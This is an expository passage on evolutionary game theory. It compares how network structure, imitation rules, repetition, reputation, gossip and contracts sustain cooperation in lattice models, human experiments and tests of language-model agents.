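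At the kink, the cooperator and the defector each have four cooperating and four defecting neighbours. Cooperating is better for both if 4 + 4S > 4T, or S > T − 1. With these payoffs, T − 1 is −0.8, so the cooperator stays and the defector switches, raising its payoff from 0.8 to 1.6. The kink moves up one row, which puts the next defector in the same position. The column fills with cooperators one at a time until the edge is flat again. The edge then stops moving unless another growing cluster runs into it.

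On the eight-neighbour lattice, diagonal edges hold under the same conditions as flat ones, so clusters can get stuck and leave a mixture of cooperators and defectors. This happened in some runs, but hardly ever on larger lattices. With four neighbours, diagonal edges move under the same condition as kinks, and Roca and colleagues never saw a mixture.

On the lattices with four and six neighbours, starting with a third of players cooperating gave the same result as starting with half. Cooperation won when S was above T − 1, which covers half of the stag hunt quadrant. In a well-mixed population that starts with a third cooperating, it wins in only a quarter of that quadrant.

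When S > T − 1, cooperation is risk-dominant, meaning that it has a higher expected payoff than defection against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. When defection is risk-dominant, the lattice instead hinders cooperation, and players who start with two thirds cooperating can end up all defecting in games where a well-mixed population would have reached full cooperation. Random and scale-free networks showed weaker effects of the same kind, for which Roca and colleagues have no clear explanation.

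### Small seeds and large populations

*Evolutionary games on the lattice* (Evilsizor and Lanchier, 2013) proved a stronger version of this for an infinite lattice. In the paper's unusual terminology, an action is selfish if a partner earns more by matching it than by taking the other action, and altruistic if the partner earns less. Cooperation is therefore selfish when R > T, and defection is selfish when P > S. By this definition, even defection is altruistic in the snowdrift game.

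| Game | Cooperation | Defection | Well-mixed population | Infinite lattice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Altruistic | Selfish | Everyone defects | Everyone defects |
| Snowdrift game | Altruistic | Altruistic | Both actions survive | Both actions survive |
| Stag hunt | Selfish | Selfish | Depends on the starting share | The more selfish action wins |

The theorem concerns the last row. Suppose each player independently starts with the more selfish action with some fixed probability above zero, however small. The chance that any given player is using that action then tends to 1 over time. In the example with S = −0.6 and T = 0.2, R − T is 0.8 and P − S is 0.6, so cooperation is the more selfish action and takes over. With the stag hunt payoffs R = 5, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 2, the differences are 1 and 2, so defection takes over the infinite lattice even if 99 percent of players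 start by cooperating, whereas a well-mixed population with that start would cooperate forever.

The proof starts with 2-by-2 blocks of players on the four-neighbour lattice, where each member has two neighbours inside the block. If all four members use the more selfish action, none of them ever switches, because that action has the larger payoff difference and is therefore the best response even when a player's neighbours are evenly split. For the same reason, a player outside the block adopts the action once two of its neighbours use it. On an infinite lattice, some region always has enough of these blocks, close enough together, for the action to keep spreading.

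A finite lattice may have no such region. Evilsizor and Lanchier show a simulation with 90,000 players in which the more selfish action started out rare and ended up confined to separate rectangles. They call such simulations misleading, which is fair for infinite lattices. But real populations of agents are finite, so the simulation may be a better guide to how they behave.

Occasional errors make it easier to escape a bad starting point. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) studied large populations of myopic players who sometimes experiment. When every player was equally likely to meet any other, the starting point largely determined what they did over any realistic period. When players met only a few neighbours, it was more reasonable to expect them to reach the risk-dominant outcome in that time.

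Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, explains the mechanism with players on a circle. Suppose 10,000 players, each with two neighbours, all defect in the stag hunt with S = −0.6 and T = 0.2. If two adjacent players cooperate by mistake, half of each one's neighbours are now cooperating, which is above the threshold of 0.43, so both keep cooperating. The players on either side of them then switch for the same reason, and cooperation spreads around the circle. If each player has a 1 percent chance of erring each round, two adjacent players will err together about once a round. In a well-mixed population, about 4,300 players would have to err at nearly the same time for cooperation to spread.

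Variation in the starting pattern can have the same effect as errors. In Blume (1993), *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, players on a lattice make no mistakes and revise in random order. If one cooperating neighbour out of four is enough to make cooperation the best reply, two adjacent cooperators are certain to lead everyone else to cooperate. A single cooperator does so with probability 4/5. It fails only if it revises before any of its four neighbours, because all four are then still defecting and it switches to defection.

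When players need a larger share of their neighbours to cooperate before they cooperate themselves, the initial group of cooperators must also be larger. Blume calculates that if players respond to everyone within a distance of 5 and the required share is below 0.42, a disc of 636 cooperators will spread over an area of any size. Once cooperation has started, it spreads more slowly on a lattice than in a well-mixed population. But when errors have to start it, the wait for enough of them matters far more than the speed of the spread.

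Experiments with people support the same conclusion. In *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), participants repeatedly played a three-player coordination game in which the best outcome for everyone was not the risk-dominant one. Those in fixed groups quickly settled on the best outcome, while those who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* also reports less coordination on the best outcome around a circle than in closed groups, and finds that neighbourhood size on the circle made no difference in the long run.

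The exception that Roca and colleagues allow, the stag hunt, is therefore a large one. Who meets whom in that game can determine whether everyone cooperates or nobody does. The network favours cooperation only when cooperation is risk-dominant, and Weidenholzer notes that societies of best responders may end up worse off than they could be. The models above also keep the network fixed. Weidenholzer reports that players who can move away from partners they dislike can often reach the better outcome, because they leave the places where others play the risk-dominant action.

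### When the temptation is strong

Someone who finds the 2005 result important could reply that an average over all snowdrift games gives little weight to the ones that matter most. Cooperation is most at risk when the temptation is strong, and such games take up little of the snowdrift quarter. Those with *r* above 0.8 cover an eighth of it, and those with *r* above 0.95 cover less than 3 percent. Roca and colleagues themselves warn that claims about promoting cooperation should specify the games they apply to.

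For strong temptations, the reply is right, since the well-mixed share of cooperators falls to zero as *r* approaches 1, while the share on the eight-neighbour lattice never falls below a ninth. But that minimum owes little to the lattice itself, because it applies to any network in which everyone has eight neighbours, including a random one. Uneven networks can do about as well. Suppose everyone starts by defecting, players take turns in random order, and *r* is so high that a player cooperates only if none of its neighbours do. A player with *d* neighbours has a 1/(*d* + 1) chance of moving before all of them, in which case it will cooperate. If players have eight links on average, the average of these chances is at least a ninth, however unevenly the links are distributed. So Roca and colleagues are right that the kind of network makes little difference here, though having only a few neighbours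 does matter.

Rare errors can make the gap much larger. Blume's earlier paper, *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993), showed that as errors become rarer, players on a lattice spend nearly all their time in the arrangements with the highest potential. In the snowdrift game, a link between a cooperator and a defector adds more to the potential than any other link. On a four-neighbour lattice with an even number of players along each side, a chessboard pattern consists entirely of such links. In the long run, half the players would therefore cooperate at any *r* between 0 and 1, even at 0.95, where the well-mixed share is 5 percent. The average over the snowdrift quarter is again one half, the same as in a well-mixed population.

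The chessboard also raises payoffs when it leaves the number of cooperators unchanged. At T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, half the players cooperate in a well-mixed population too, but random pairing sometimes matches two defectors, which lowers the average payoff. A player with four partners earns an average of 3 in the well-mixed population and 4 on the chessboard. Szabó and colleagues simulated this game on a lattice of 4,000 by 4,000. When players occasionally made switches that lowered their own payoff, patches of chessboard merged and the average payoff kept rising towards 4. When players never made such switches, as in the 2005 model, the lattice soon froze into small, mismatched patches and the average payoff stopped short of 4.

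A real population might not get that far. Even with errors, the remaining shortfall in payoff shrank only with the square root of time, so the elapsed time had to quadruple to halve it. The errors also have to be rare relative to what a player loses by making them, and at high *r* a lone cooperator loses very little by stopping.

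## The case that networks protect cooperation through imitation

Best responders in a prisoner's dilemma all end up defecting, whatever network they play on. Cooperation can survive if players instead copy the neighbour who earned most. Cooperators inside a group of cooperators can earn more than the defectors at its edge, so the group's members copy each other and keep cooperating.

### How a block of cooperators survives

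Nowak and May's 1992 model used the eight-neighbour lattice, with R = 1, S = P = 0 and T between 1 and 2. All players revise together. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, works through what happens to a 3-by-3 block of cooperators surrounded by defectors. In this map of their payoffs, the plain numbers belong to cooperators and the multiples of T to defectors:

```
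 T   2T   3T   2T    T
2T    3    5    3   2T
3T    5    8    5   3T
2T    3    5    3   2T
 T   2T   3T   2T    T
```

When defectors surround a three-by-three block of cooperators, a defector next to the middle of a side has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T. The most successful of those neighbours earns 5. If T is below 5/3, the defector copies that neighbour and the block grows. At T = 1.6, for example, the defector earns only 4.8, and 12 of the 16 defectors around the block start cooperating. If T is between 5/3 and 8/3, neither the defectors nor the cooperators switch. The eight outer cooperators keep cooperating because they are all next to the one in the centre, which earns 8, more than any defector next to them. The block breaks up only when T exceeds 8/3.

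Since S equals P, these payoffs lie on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. But the block also survives in a proper prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The centre then earns 24, the cooperators in the middle of each side earn 15, and no defector earns more than 20, so the block neither grows nor shrinks. Best responders in the same positions would all defect on their next move.

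Imitation can also destroy the block. If the player in the centre defects once by mistake, it earns 40, so its eight neighbours copy it and no cooperators remain in the block.

Segovia-Martin ran the model 1,000 times for each value of T, with 10,000 players, half of whom cooperated at the start. On the lattice, cooperation stayed high until T reached about 1.55, then fell to 43 percent at T = 1.60, 21 percent at 1.65 and 0.02 percent at 1.67. The last figure is an average of two players per run. Since surviving cooperators came in rectangles of at least nine, most runs must have ended with none.

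The collapse starts before T reaches 5/3, while 3-by-3 blocks can still grow. Irregular clusters stop growing at lower values of T, and they are much more common than complete blocks in a random starting pattern. Stray cooperators also hurt cooperation by raising the payoffs of nearby defectors, which makes those defectors harder to convert.

For comparison, Segovia-Martin used a random network in which everyone also had eight neighbours. Cooperation there had already fallen to 19 percent at T = 1.45, and it was about 0.1 percent from 1.55 onwards. The surviving cooperators were mostly arranged in stars, each with a central cooperator and eight cooperating neighbours. The centre earns 8 and its neighbours earn only 1 each, but they copy the centre and keep cooperating. A complete star can survive at any T below 8, but a random start rarely produces one. So when T is high, cooperation depends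 on whether one of a few stable arrangements happens to form in the first rounds.

The benefit to cooperation also depends heavily on agents copying the best neighbour every time. Roca and colleagues found that the lattice helped cooperation up to a T of about 1.7 under that rule, but only up to about 1.15 under the gentler replicator rule. They argue that this difference in rules, rather than in how clusters form, explains why Hauert and Doebeli found that a lattice often hurts cooperation in the snowdrift game.

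They also found that cooperation depends on whether a player's neighbours are linked to each other. Imitating the best neighbour greatly increased cooperation on the eight-neighbour lattice, where many neighbours are linked. On the four-neighbour lattice, where none are, the results resembled those for a random network. An older objection, that cooperation survives only because all players update their strategies at once, applied only to a small range of games, mostly snowdrift games with a high T.

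### When the benefit exceeds the number of neighbours

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) proposes a condition that does not require tracing individual clusters. For every neighbour, a cooperator loses *c* and gives that neighbour a benefit *b*, so T = *b*, R = *b* − *c*, S = −*c* and P = 0. This is always a prisoner's dilemma. If everyone has *k* neighbours, selection favours cooperation when *b*/*c* > *k*.

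The rule assumes death–birth updating. A random player gives up its action (or dies, in the biological version) and takes over the action of one of its neighbours, with better-paid neighbours more likely to be the model. On a ring, where *k* is 2, it is easy to see where the condition comes from. Suppose a long row of cooperators meets a long row of defectors:

| Player | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperator further back | 2*b* − 2*c* |
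| Cooperator at the border | *b* − 2*c* |
| Defector at the border | *b* |
| Defector further back | 0 |

When the defector at the border revises, it can copy the cooperator across the border, whose payoff is *b* − 2*c*, or the defector behind it, whose payoff is 0. When the cooperator at the border revises, it can copy the cooperator behind it, whose payoff is 2*b* − 2*c*, or the defector across the border, whose payoff is *b*. In both cases the cooperating neighbour has the higher payoff if *b* > 2*c*, which is the rule for *k* = 2.

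For other payoffs, cooperation is favoured if

(*k* + 1)R + (*k* − 1)S > (*k* − 1)T + (*k* + 1)P.

Substituting the payoffs above gives 2*b* > 2*kc*, which is the same rule. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the inequality holds for two neighbours but fails for three or more. Yet a block of nine cooperators can still survive in that game on the eight-neighbour lattice when players always copy the best earner, so the two imitation rules can give different results for the same game.

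The rule was derived for large populations under weak selection, meaning that payoffs have only a small effect on who copies whom. "Favoured" means that cooperators will make up more than half the population in the long run, perhaps only 51 percent, if players also switch strategies at random on rare occasions. Evilsizor and Lanchier dropped the assumption of weak selection and proved that cooperators can still take over an infinite line of players, each with two neighbours, in some prisoner's dilemmas.

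The rule fails under birth–death updating, where a player is chosen to reproduce with a probability that rises with its payoff, and its action replaces that of a random neighbour. At the border on the ring, a cooperator with payoff *b* − 2*c* now competes with a defector with payoff *b*, so the defector has the higher payoff however large the benefit. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) shows that under weak selection, birth–death updating never favours cooperation on a graph where every player has the same number of neighbours, wherever the cooperators start.

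When links differ in strength, the number of neighbours is no longer the right measure. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, replace it with an "effective degree" for networks where every player's links add up to the same total weight. An agent that did nearly all its business with two of its twenty partners would presumably have a low effective degree.

### Hubs that others copy

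In 2005 Santos and Pacheco reported that cooperation does especially well on scale-free networks. Roca and colleagues attribute this to the hubs. A hub plays more games than its neighbours, so it tends to earn more, and they copy it. If the hub defects, its neighbours become defectors too, and it loses the cooperators it was exploiting. If it cooperates, its neighbours start cooperating and its payoff rises further.

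A cooperating hub gets this head start only if it earns something even from defectors, which requires S to be above zero. The gain is therefore largest in the snowdrift game. It is smaller in the prisoner's dilemma, where it depends heavily on the update rule.

The advantage of heterogeneous networks also depends on extra links taking little away from an agent's payoff. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* subtracts an amount from a player's payoff for each game it joins, and finds that heterogeneous networks enhance cooperation when this amount is small. A large deduction eliminates the hubs' lead, because hubs play the most games. An agent that has to spend computing time on every counterpart would face such a deduction.

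### What people do on networks

Experiments testing these models on people have produced conflicting results. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) arranged participants in a ring and told them after each round what their neighbours had done and earned. In the first experiment, students had two neighbours each and the benefit was six times the cost. Cooperation stayed high for 50 rounds when neighbours were fixed and declined when the researchers shuffled everyone's position each round.

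A second experiment, with 1,163 online workers, gave each player two, four or six neighbours (*k*) and set the benefit of cooperation at two, four or six times its cost (*b*/*c*). After the first few rounds, cooperation held steady in the combinations where *b*/*c* was above *k* and kept falling in the others, including those where *b*/*c* equalled *k*. Where it held steady, cooperators had more cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Cooperation again declined when neighbours were shuffled.

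Most earlier experiments had found no benefit from fixed networks, and Rand and colleagues point out that in most of them players had too many neighbours relative to the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperating (*b*/*c*). In the lattice experiment in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, for example, each player had eight neighbours, but the payoffs were equivalent to a *b*/*c* of only 5.67.

This explanation doesn't account for the results in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012). The experiment used the same payoffs, but players had only four neighbours on a lattice and an average of about three on a heterogeneous network. Both networks satisfy the condition, yet cooperation on each fell from around 60 percent to around 30 percent.

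| | Rand and colleagues | Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 109 students and 1,163 online workers | 1,229 pupils aged 17 and 18 |
| Separate groups | 13 and 48 | One per network |
| Neighbours | 2, 4 or 6 | 4 on the lattice, 2 to 16 on the other network |
| *b*/*c* or equivalent | 2, 4 or 6 | 5.67 |
| Cooperating with a defector | Costs the player points | Earns 0, the same as defecting |
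| Rounds with fixed neighbours | 50 and 15 | 51 |
| Who played with shuffled neighbours | Other participants | The same pupils, afterwards |

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) ran language models on the same two networks. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, they report that the pupils' average rates of cooperation with fixed neighbours were 0.368 on the lattice and 0.405 on the heterogeneous network. With shuffled neighbours, the rates were 0.292 and 0.322.

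The drop after shuffling does not show the effect of losing fixed neighbours, because the pupils had already played 51 rounds and began the second part at the low level of cooperation they had reached in the first. The comparison between the two networks is more reliable, because different pupils played on each at the same time. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute the small gap between the networks to a difference in how much the two groups cooperated at the start.

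Rand and colleagues object that one group per network gives only two independent observations, and that the teenagers may have experimented more than the participants in their own online experiment. The first objection is fair because players in a network influence each other. The second is a guess, though experimentation can break up clusters. In the online experiment, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1 percent of the time when *b*/*c* was above *k*, and 14.1 percent of the time when it was not.

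The Spanish data also show what the pupils did instead of imitating. They could see their neighbours' earnings, adjusted for the number of links, but differences in earnings did not predict their next move. What mattered was their own last action and how many of their neighbours had cooperated. On the lattice, the fitted probabilities of cooperating were:

| Last action | No neighbours cooperated | All neighbours cooperated |
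|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Defected | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this moody conditional cooperation. People who have just cooperated are more likely to cooperate again when others cooperate, while those who have just defected are, if anything, more likely to defect again. Some pupils nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected. A computer made about one move in ten for pupils who ran out of time, usually by repeating their last action, so the table somewhat overstates how often pupils chose to repeat an action.

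This behaviour leaves little for the network to do. Suppose cooperators and defectors see the same share *x* of cooperating neighbours. The fitted probabilities then imply that cooperation settles where

*x* = *x*(0.457 + 0.122*x*) + (1 − *x*)(0.350 − 0.149*x*),

which gives *x* ≈ 0.37, close to the observed 0.368. The fit comes from the same data, so the match isn't an independent test, but no feature of the lattice enters the calculation. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had already predicted, from a model with the same mix of players, that very different networks would produce the same level of cooperation. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits the Spanish data with another rule, in which players weigh their own gain against conforming to what others do. That rule does not involve copying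 high earners either.

Rand and colleagues tested a condition that comes from a model of imitation, but their results do not show that people imitate. They suggest another reason the condition might work. A cooperator with *k* neighbours pays *kc* in total and receives *b* from each neighbour who cooperates. When *b*/*c* is above *k*, one cooperating neighbour is enough to leave the cooperator better off than if everyone defected. People who keep cooperating as long as they do not lose by it would produce the same pattern without looking at anyone else's earnings. The experiments are decent evidence that fixed neighbours can help people cooperate, but weak evidence for the mechanism Nowak and May proposed.

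### Adding agents to a network of imitators

Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, ask how many automated agents it would take to steer a population towards cooperation. They assume that people follow death–birth updating under weak selection. The agents occupy random positions in the network and never change their behaviour, and in the basic model nobody copies them. A neutral agent gives every neighbour a payoff of zero, while an agent modelled on tit-for-tat gives cooperators *b* − *c* and defectors zero.

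If agents fill a share *p* of the network, their thresholds can be rearranged into modified versions of the rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues:

- With neutral agents, cooperation is favoured when *b*/*c* > *k* − *p*(*k* − 1).
- With tit-for-tat agents, it is favoured when *b*/*c* > *k* / (1 + *p*(*k* − 1)).

With four neighbours each and a *b*/*c* of 3.5, a network made up only of people does not meet the condition. Adding neutral agents is enough to meet it once they make up more than a sixth of the network, and adding tit-for-tat agents is enough once they make up about 5 percent. Neutral agents help simply by taking up places, which leaves each person with fewer human neighbours.

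Too many agents undo the effect by separating people from the cooperators they might have copied. In simulations with these payoffs, cooperation peaked when agents made up 40 to 50 percent of the network, far more than a light intervention. Fu and colleagues found a similar optimum when language models controlled the agents under set policies, such as always cooperating, though they still simulated the rest of the population.

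The thresholds depend on the assumed update rule. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that people may revise their behaviour differently, and the Spanish pupils did. If people respond to their neighbours' actions but not their earnings, an agent could still influence them by cooperating, but these formulas would not predict how many agents are needed.

### When owners copy successful agents

Imitation could describe a population of AI agents even if no agent ever copies another. An owner whose purchasing agent does badly might replace it with a copy of a more successful competitor's agent, including its model, instructions and settings. Over many replacements, behaviour that earns more would spread. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* interprets death–birth updating similarly, as someone deciding to revise their strategy and choosing among their neighbours' strategies according to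 how well these have done.

The network protects cooperation in this way only if owners copy locally. In Nowak and May's model, players copy only those they play against, but owners might copy the top agent in a public ranking. Suppose 10,000 players on the eight-neighbour lattice start by cooperating or defecting at random. About 20 defectors will have eight cooperating neighbours and earn 8T each, more than anyone else. If every owner copies the top earner, the whole population defects in the next round.

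Whether imitation favours cooperation also depends on who starts the replacement and how many counterparts each agent has. An owner who drops a poor agent and picks a new one from those its neighbours use is following something like death–birth updating, which can favour cooperation. If the makers of successful agents expand by displacing a neighbour's agent, regardless of what it was earning, the process is closer to birth–death updating, which cannot. If an agent has to treat 50 counterparts alike and has equally strong links to each, death–birth updating favours cooperation only if the agent's help gives each counterpart more than 50 times what it costs to provide.

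Competing owners are also unlikely to rely on copying alone. A firm can try new settings and see whether its agent earns more. The owner of the agent at the centre of a cooperating block would then find that defecting raises the agent's payoff from 24 to 40, and neighbouring owners would have a new top earner to copy.

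## The case that repetition, reputation and contracts matter more than the graph

An owner may gain by having its agent defect from the centre of a cooperating block, but may end up worse off if the neighbours stop cooperating in response or a contract makes the owner pay compensation. Some researchers therefore look for the source of cooperation in the rules of interaction. They argue that the shape of the graph is secondary if the rules make cooperation in a selfish owner's interest.

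### The repeated-game condition

Suppose two players are in the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and after each round there is a probability δ that they play another. Both follow a "grim trigger" strategy, which means cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. A player who always cooperates expects a total of

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

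δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the threshold for δ is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting 9. At δ = 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 5.25.

The threshold is the same for an agent with eight neighbours who all retaliate. By defecting, the agent at the centre of the block would get 40 once and 8 per round afterwards, instead of 24 per round. The threshold is therefore (40 − 24)/(40 − 8), which is also 0.5.

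Repetition can sustain cooperation only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they do, both will defect in it, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. Even if they don't know, cooperation isn't guaranteed, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium.

In the snowdrift game, a threat of permanent mutual defection isn't credible, because a player whose partner always defects does better by cooperating. The wronged player can instead defect from then on and leave the offender to shovel alone, which gives the offender S per round. With T = 5, R = 3 and S = 1, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − S), again 0.5. But repetition achieves less here than in the prisoner's dilemma, because two best responders who take turns revising already end up with one shovelling and the other free riding,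 for payoffs of 1 and 5. If both shovel, they get 3 each, which is a fairer split of the same total.

A myopic best responder ignores all of this. If its partner in the prisoner's dilemma has just cooperated, it compares the payoff of 5 for defecting with the 3 for cooperating, and defects. Raising the continuation probability to 0.99 would not change its choice.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) compares two kinds of agent built on the same language model, Qwen 3.5-27B, each playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. One-step agents predicted the other player's next action and chose a reply. Planners inferred the other player's strategy and simulated how different plans would turn out over many rounds. Both were given a description of a cooperative strategy and told to expect the other player to follow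 it. Late in the game, the one-step agents followed the cooperative path in 0 percent of rounds and the planners in 99.5 percent. When agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy results, the planners' figure fell to 72.7 percent. The prompt gave the planners a lot of help, so this is better evidence that they can maintain cooperation than that they would discover it.

### Four rules compared

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of making cooperation pay. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The instructions told every model to maximise its own points. There were four games:

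- a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0
- a three-player public goods game, in which giving up one point pays half a point to every player
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns
- a traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each choose a price and the cheaper one gains at the other's expense

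When the models played a game only once, the five newer ones nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about 20 percent of the time in the public goods game.

The researchers then added one of four rules. Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed them the records of that partner's past partners. Under mediation, players could delegate their decision to a mediator with a public plan, such as cooperating if everyone delegates and defecting otherwise. Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on what each player did. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

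A contract can work without any future rounds, because it changes the payoffs of the current one. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, each cooperator collects 3 points from the other player:

| With the contract | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Defect | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |

Cooperating is now the best reply to either action, so even a myopic best responder cooperates.

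The table below shows how far each rule restored cooperation. The first column of results gives the average payoff across the four games, scaled so that 0 percent means everyone defects and 100 percent means everyone cooperates. The next column covers only the prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperative choice in that game adds one point to the pair's total, so the percentage is also the share of choices that were cooperative (with earlier rounds counting for more in repeated play). The last column gives payoffs on the same scale after a simulation in which users kept switching to models that earned more.

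| Rule | Payoff, all four games | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Payoff after users switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 32% | 41% | Not tested |
| Reputation, fuller records | 23% | 36% | Not tested |
| Mediation | 70% | 83% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 84% | 100% |

The last column is relevant to what happens when owners copy successful agents. Without a rule, switching to better earners eliminated the little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediation or contracts, models that cooperated with each other earned more, so switching made cooperation nearly universal. The simulated users could choose any model, so this happened without clusters or a network.

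Tewolde and colleagues also prove that each rule can support full cooperation in equilibrium, although rules that depend on future rounds require those rounds to be likely enough. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under every rule, so the theory doesn't predict which rule will work best. The experimental ranking therefore adds information, though each combination of models ran only three times and the contracts took effect automatically.

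Contracts benefited some models more than others. On the same scale, Gemini without reasoning averaged 114 percent, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 56 percent. An owner who competes with the other side may care about that gap as much as the total.

The ranking also depends on the game. In a stag hunt, which the researchers ran as a check, the average payoff was 3.7 without a rule, 5.0 with the simpler form of reputation and 4.3 with contracts. This makes sense, because a player in a stag hunt needs reassurance about its partner more than it needs compensation. The study did not include a snowdrift game.

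With reputation, models unexpectedly cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records, cooperation fell from 54 to 32 percent as the continuation probability rose from 0.7 to 0.9, although a longer future should make a good record more valuable. With those records, the models were evidently not acting on the repeated-game condition.

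### Gossip among agents that never meet again

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, got much better results from reputation. Nine agents alternated between donor and recipient in a game where the donor could give up 1 point so that the recipient gained 5. Each pair met only once, so a recipient could never return the favour. In the version with gossip, the recipient then chose a tone, from praise to harsh criticism, and wrote a message about the donor that every agent could read later.

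Call the cost *c*, the benefit *b* and the weight an agent gives to the next round γ. An agent that always cooperates, among others who do the same, pays *c* now, receives *b* in the next round, pays *c* in the one after, and so on. Its total is

−*c* + γ*b* − γ²*c* + … = (γ*b* − *c*)/(1 − γ²).

If it defects and the others then refuse to help it, it gets 0. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if γ ≥ *c*/*b*, which is 0.2 in this game. This is the same condition as in the repeated game, because (T − R)/(T − P) equals *c*/*b* when T = *b*, R = *b* − *c* and P = 0. With honest gossip, strangers can punish a defector just as a regular partner would.

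This condition does not depend on the number of neighbours. It only requires *b*/*c* to reach 1/γ, which is about 1.01 when γ is 0.99. For imitators with 50 neighbours, the rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues requires a benefit of more than 50 times the cost. This difference is the best theoretical argument that the rules matter more than the graph.

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, with five runs each. The table shows how often donors cooperated:

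| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

Most models cooperated when cooperation could benefit them and defected when it could not. When the researchers lowered γ to 0.1, below the threshold, DeepSeek's reasoning version stopped cooperating altogether and o4-mini almost did. GPT-4o mini cooperated regardless, which looks more like a behavioural default than a response to incentives.

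The proof that gossip can sustain cooperation relies on recipients telling the truth. In the proof, they have no reason to lie, because a message about a donor doesn't affect the recipient's own payoff. Competing firms often do have a reason, because a rival's bad reputation can bring them business. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and made false accusations against the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers, partly because they checked messages against their own experience. This is encouraging, but a firm that lies once about an important deal is harder to catch than two agents that lie in an obvious pattern.

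It is hard to say why reputation worked so much better here than in *CoopEval*, because the two setups differed in several ways. Here, cooperation produced five times what the cooperator gave up instead of twice, future payoffs counted for more, and agents read judgements of past behaviour as well as records of it. The judgements probably helped. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1 that had no agreed meaning, cooperation dropped sharply. Even with an agreed meaning, several models did worse than with full messages.

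### What a deployment has to provide

Repetition and reputation support cooperation only if others can recognise a defector later. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that people can start and end AI agents at will, so an agent may lack the stable reputation that long-term reciprocity needs. *Agent Contracts* (2026) similarly notes that punishment means little to an agent that its owner creates for one task and then discards. The obvious remedy is to attach the agent's record to the owner, who will still be around for the next deal.

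Other agents must also be able to tell what an agent did. The effect of failing at either can be calculated. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, defecting gains 2 points now and costs 2 in each later round, of which there are δ/(1 − δ) on average. Suppose a defector escapes punishment with probability *w*, because nobody notices or because its owner comes back under a new name. The expected loss shrinks by a factor of 1 − *w*, and cooperation requires

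δ ≥ 1/(2 − *w*).

If half of all defectors escape punishment, the continuation probability δ needed to sustain cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.67. At δ = 0.8, cooperation can survive if up to three quarters escape. If all escape, no δ below 1 is enough.

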